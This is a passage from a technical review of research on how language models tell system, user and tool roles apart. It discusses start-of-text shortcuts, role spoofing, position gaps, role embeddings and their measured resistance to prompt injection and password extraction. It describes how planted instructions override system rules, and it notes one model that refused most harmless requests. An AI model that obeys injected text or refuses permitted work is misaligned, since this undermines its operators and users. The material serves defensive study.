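To test whether the model used the roles, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The model's replies largely stayed the same instead of switching to the other task. The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, with target replies that followed whatever was now in the system message. Because a given kind of task could now appear in either message, the kind of task no longer revealed the message's role. The retrained model resisted 94%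 to 96% of messages in three test sets and 72% in the fourth.

These promising results all came from system messages that contained only the key instruction, but real ones often open with general remarks. When the team put "You are an AI assistant" and a few more general sentences before the key instruction, the retrained model resisted far fewer hostile messages. Putting the same sentences after the instruction lowered its resistance much less.

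A closer measurement used a task whose correct answer was always "Yes" or "No", with a user message designed to draw out a different word. Accuracy was 100% when the key instruction came first. It fell below 50% with the first sentences added before that instruction, then declined slowly with further additions.

The meaning of added sentences might distract a model, so Wang and colleagues tried inserting empty tokens, such as line breaks, instead. They then left the text unchanged and raised the key instruction's position numbers to make it appear further from the start. In both experiments, as the key instruction's distance from the start grew, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. The researchers infer that the model gave special authority to the tokens nearest the start and treated everything after them alike, whether it came from the system or the user.

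Truncation should weaken early text, but fine-tuning here did nearly the opposite. It gave the opening so much influence that a rule lost its force when it came slightly later.

Ye and colleagues found a related pattern in the activations of existing models. They trained probes on identical web text wrapped in the markers of different roles, so only the markers differed. The probes' signal for "system" fell steadily as text got further from the start of the prompt, and inserting system markers did not change this. Ye and colleagues suggest that this decline explains why long system prompts lose priority. The probes measure an internal signal, not obedience, but the result makes it less likely that the start-of-text shortcut is specific to one small dataset.

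### A guess about pretraining

Wang and colleagues think a model relies on closeness to the start of the text because the more reliable signals of role are too weak. The training prompts were short, so the position numbers of system and user text were similar, and the role markers are only a few tokens. They also guess that fine-tuning can build more easily on a pretrained model's ability to mark the first tokens of a text than on its ability to recognize role markers. Pretrained models are already very good at marking the first tokens, as the attention sink suggests, while text with role markers is rare in pretraining data.

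This proposal connects pretraining data to role precedence more directly than any other, but it is untested. Experiments on attention sinks suggest that a network can identify the first position under almost any data layout, so that ability probably owes more to the architecture than to the data. The proposal also depends on role markers being rare in pretraining data. If that rarity matters, a model pretrained on more conversations with markers would rely less on the start of the text. No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of such data.

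The available evidence doesn't clearly favour the guess. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been trained on chats full of role markers, and it still learned the shortcut. Gemma 2 has no system role in its chat template, so the team had to add one, and Gemma had to learn it from the new examples alone. Yet after both models were trained on the same 2,300 examples, Gemma did better than Llama on all four test sets. The two models differ in too many ways for this to refute the guess, but the unfamiliar role evidently didn't seriously handicap Gemma.

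Packing and truncation have little to do with this guess, which is about how often role markers occur in the text. That frequency would stay about the same however engineers cut and joined the text.

### Which cue does a model learn first?

The closest thing to a test is a miniature training pipeline in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), which uses conversations made of random tokens. User messages and tool results draw their tokens from two different distributions. The assistant's reply draws from a third distribution after a user message and a fourth after a tool result. To predict the reply, the model therefore has to identify whether the preceding message came from the user or a tool, using either the tokens in that message or the markers around it.

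A transformer with two layers went through three stages of training:

| Stage | Steps | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 | 90% have no separators or role names; 10% mark each message with ordinary tokens |
| Instruction tuning | 200 | Special tokens and a role name mark every message |
| Further training | 400 | The same, but half the documents include messages whose content is typical of the other role |

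After instruction tuning, the model was almost perfect on ordinary conversations, and it identified senders by content. Nearly all its attention went to nearby message tokens and very little to the markers.

Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. If users and tools are equally common, the evidence from a message of $n$ tokens adds up as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{user}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{tool}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{D_u(x_i)}{D_t(x_i)}$$

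where $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ are the probabilities of token $x$ in user messages and tool results. Ten tokens that are each twice as likely from a user give odds of $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. The toy messages average about 32 tokens. Content alone can nearly settle who the sender is, which leaves the model little to gain from learning the markers.

In the third stage, a message's content no longer predicted its role, but the correct reply still depended on the true sender. The model shifted its attention to the role names at the start of messages. However, it had learned only what a message boundary looks like, and did not distinguish the special tokens from the ordinary tokens that had marked messages in pretraining.

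The last two stages couldn't have taught the model that distinction, because ordinary markers never appear in them. Edelman and colleagues show this with a two-layer network they built by hand, in which one parameter sets how much an ordinary marker counts as a boundary. Changing that parameter doesn't affect the network's role scores for the later training data, so the loss is the same for every value. In pretraining, however, ordinary markers were real boundaries. A habit learned there could survive because no later example contradicts it, although the researchers don't prove that training produces their hand-built network.

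This complicates the guess about rare markers. The pipeline kept the share of marked conversations at 10%, so we can't tell whether a larger share would help. If the extra conversations used ordinary text as markers, as transcripts on the web do, they might strengthen the model's tendency to treat anything that looks like a boundary as a real one.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a given snippet of a conversation. They trained one version on messages with misleading content and another on messages with misleading surface structure. Each went from 0% to 100% accuracy on new examples of the kind it was trained on. The version trained on structure stayed at 0% on content, while the version trained on content scored 0% on one test of structure and 36.2% on another. In this large model too, training against one misleading cue mostly did not stop the model from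 being misled by the other.

### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies for the start-of-text shortcut. They reduced it by training on examples with general sentences inserted before the key instruction. Retraining the role markers' vectors to make them more distinctive had little effect. Their main proposal changes the position numbers of all the user's tokens.

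If the last system token is at position $k$, the next token normally gets position $k+1$. The new method gives it $k+1+d$, where $d$ is a fixed gap. Here is a short sequence with $d = 512$:

| Token | Usual position | Position with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| (start token) | 0 | 0 |
| (system marker) | 1 | 1 |
| Count | 2 | 2 |
| the | 3 | 3 |
| verbs | 4 | 4 |
| (end marker) | 5 | 5 |
| (user marker) | 6 | 518 |
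| Sing | 7 | 519 |
| and | 8 | 520 |
| dance | 9 | 521 |

"Sing" is still right before "and", but it is now 515 positions from "verbs" instead of three. Llama's attention uses the distances between tokens, so the gap affects every comparison between a system token and a user token, but not comparisons within a message. The software assigns the position numbers, so nothing a user writes can remove the gap.

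The team tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and chose 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma, based on validation loss. The table gives the share of hostile messages that each model resisted.

| Model and training | Gandalf, first set | Gandalf, second set | TensorTrust, extraction | TensorTrust, access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama, 2,300 examples | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
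| Llama, same examples, retrained markers | 93% | 89% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama, same examples, position gap | 85% | 94% | 62% | 37% |
| Llama, with swapped examples, no gap | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |
| Gemma, 2,300 examples | 99% | 100% | 70% | 37% |
| Gemma, same examples, position gap | 99% | 100% | 92% | 50% |

The gap helped most on the TensorTrust extraction set and slightly hurt Llama on one of the others. Swapped examples helped Llama more than the gap did on three sets and equally on the fourth. The gap was more useful against the start-of-text shortcut. When the training data included swapped examples and general sentences came before the key instruction, models trained with a gap consistently did better than those trained without one. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% to 97% with a gap and 98% without.

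These results also count against the simple explanation that models disregard system messages because of their distance. The gap puts the system message hundreds of positions further from the user's message, yet it made the models obey the system message more. Distance doesn't necessarily weaken an instruction if training teaches the model to treat distance as a sign of priority.

### Role embeddings

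A more direct method is to attach the role to every token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that only a few tokens in a chat template carry any information about rank, and that this signal may fade in a long message. Their method adds a learned vector for the role, called a role or segment embedding, to each token's usual vector:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

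Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The word "translate" therefore enters the network as a different vector in a system message than in a web page. Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so four role vectors add only 16,384 parameters to its roughly eight billion.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instruction data and planted instructions in the text it had to process. The model resisted an average of 50.6% of them with special markers alone and 66.4% with role embeddings. A second pair of models also trained on hostile examples, and both resisted more than 99% of familiar attacks. When the researchers moved the planted text to places not used in the training examples, resistance fell to 82.9% with markers alone and 90.3% with role embeddings. The models had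 apparently learned, in part, where hostile text tends to be. Role embeddings reduced this reliance on position but did not remove it. The study covered only single exchanges and models of 8 to 13 billion parameters.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) later reported less favourable results in *ASIDE*, after fine-tuning six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on harmless data. Role embeddings gave no consistent improvement over special markers and a prompt explaining which part was the instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B with role embeddings, a linear probe could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the first layer. In later layers, the probe did about as well with role embeddings as without them, because training did little to make the network preserve the distinction.

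Zverev and colleagues mark data tokens by rotating their vectors instead. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. For their main measure, they place the same unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. Models with rotation scored 12 to 44 points higher than the models with markers and a prompt.

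They also checked whether the rotation itself was responsible by giving a planted instruction the unrotated vectors that normally mark text as an instruction. The model then carried it out almost twice as often. The prompt was otherwise identical, so wording and position can't explain the difference.

*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes keeping the signal from fading by adding a role vector at every layer of the network, with a separate set of vectors for each layer.

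Role embeddings may also work differently from how their inventors intended. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that removing them from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on five ranks reduced the share of conflicts it resolved correctly only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but increased the share of harmless requests it refused from 2.4% to 57.6%. The researchers suggest that without role embeddings the model could detect that a prompt had marked sections but couldn't connect each section to a rank, so it refused by default.

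The same study also presented its conflicts as plain text, with all the markers removed. The model with role embeddings resolved 84.3% of them correctly, more than it did with the markers, and even the original Llama model resolved 66.0%. The wording and order of most of these conflicts evidently show which instruction should win, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model uses roles. The results come from one model and a single training run per method.

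### Can more data remove the shortcuts?

Wang and colleagues argue that adding examples for each new shortcut leads to an endless cycle, because any training setup is likely to produce another. Edelman and colleagues similarly call it brittle to keep adding edge cases. Ye and colleagues add that the cycle also does harm, because a model that learns to distrust a certain style of text has to distrust it even in legitimate messages where that style belongs.

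The case for more data is stronger than this suggests. Swapped examples work because they make a cue useless. If a translation task is as likely to appear in the user's message as in the system's, the model can't use it to identify the role. Developers can vary wording, task, length and position together, without first finding each shortcut. OpenAI designed IH-Challenge to include varied tasks, and Guo and colleagues found gains on conflicts unlike those in training. In Wang and colleagues' own results, the data remedy helped Llama more than the position gap did on most test sets.

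There is also some evidence that models already represent the information they need to tell roles apart. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested phrases such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", which appeared either as an instruction to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. The researchers varied the phrase's role independently of whether it was in quotation marks. They trained a classifier on the model's activations, then tested it with the pairing of role and quotation marks reversed. It scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, while a classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and format scored 0.51. The surrounding words set the role in this experiment, not a chat template, but the result makes it hard to maintain that models represent only surface cues. Models may still represent the role without acting on it.

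Some role training does seem to affect behaviour. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, the two gpt-oss models followed a policy placed last far more often when it was a developer message than when it was a user message with the same words and label. Neither closeness to the start nor wording can explain that difference.

The endless cycle is therefore a prediction, based on only two shortcuts in two small models. The stronger argument for Wang and colleagues' view concerns testing. Their retrained model looked sound until someone put a harmless sentence before the key instruction, and no score on familiar prompts could have revealed the problem. Training data can remove a cue that developers know to vary, but they can't be sure it removes the ones they haven't thought of. A position gap or a rotated vector at least gives the model a signal that always matches the role, though the fading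 role embeddings show that a model may not use it.

A model can also learn roles only partially. For tool calls and file writes, the developer role made the same gpt-oss models less likely to obey an opening policy. Unless the placement of the tool definitions explains this, the models learned in training to use the role for some decisions but not others.
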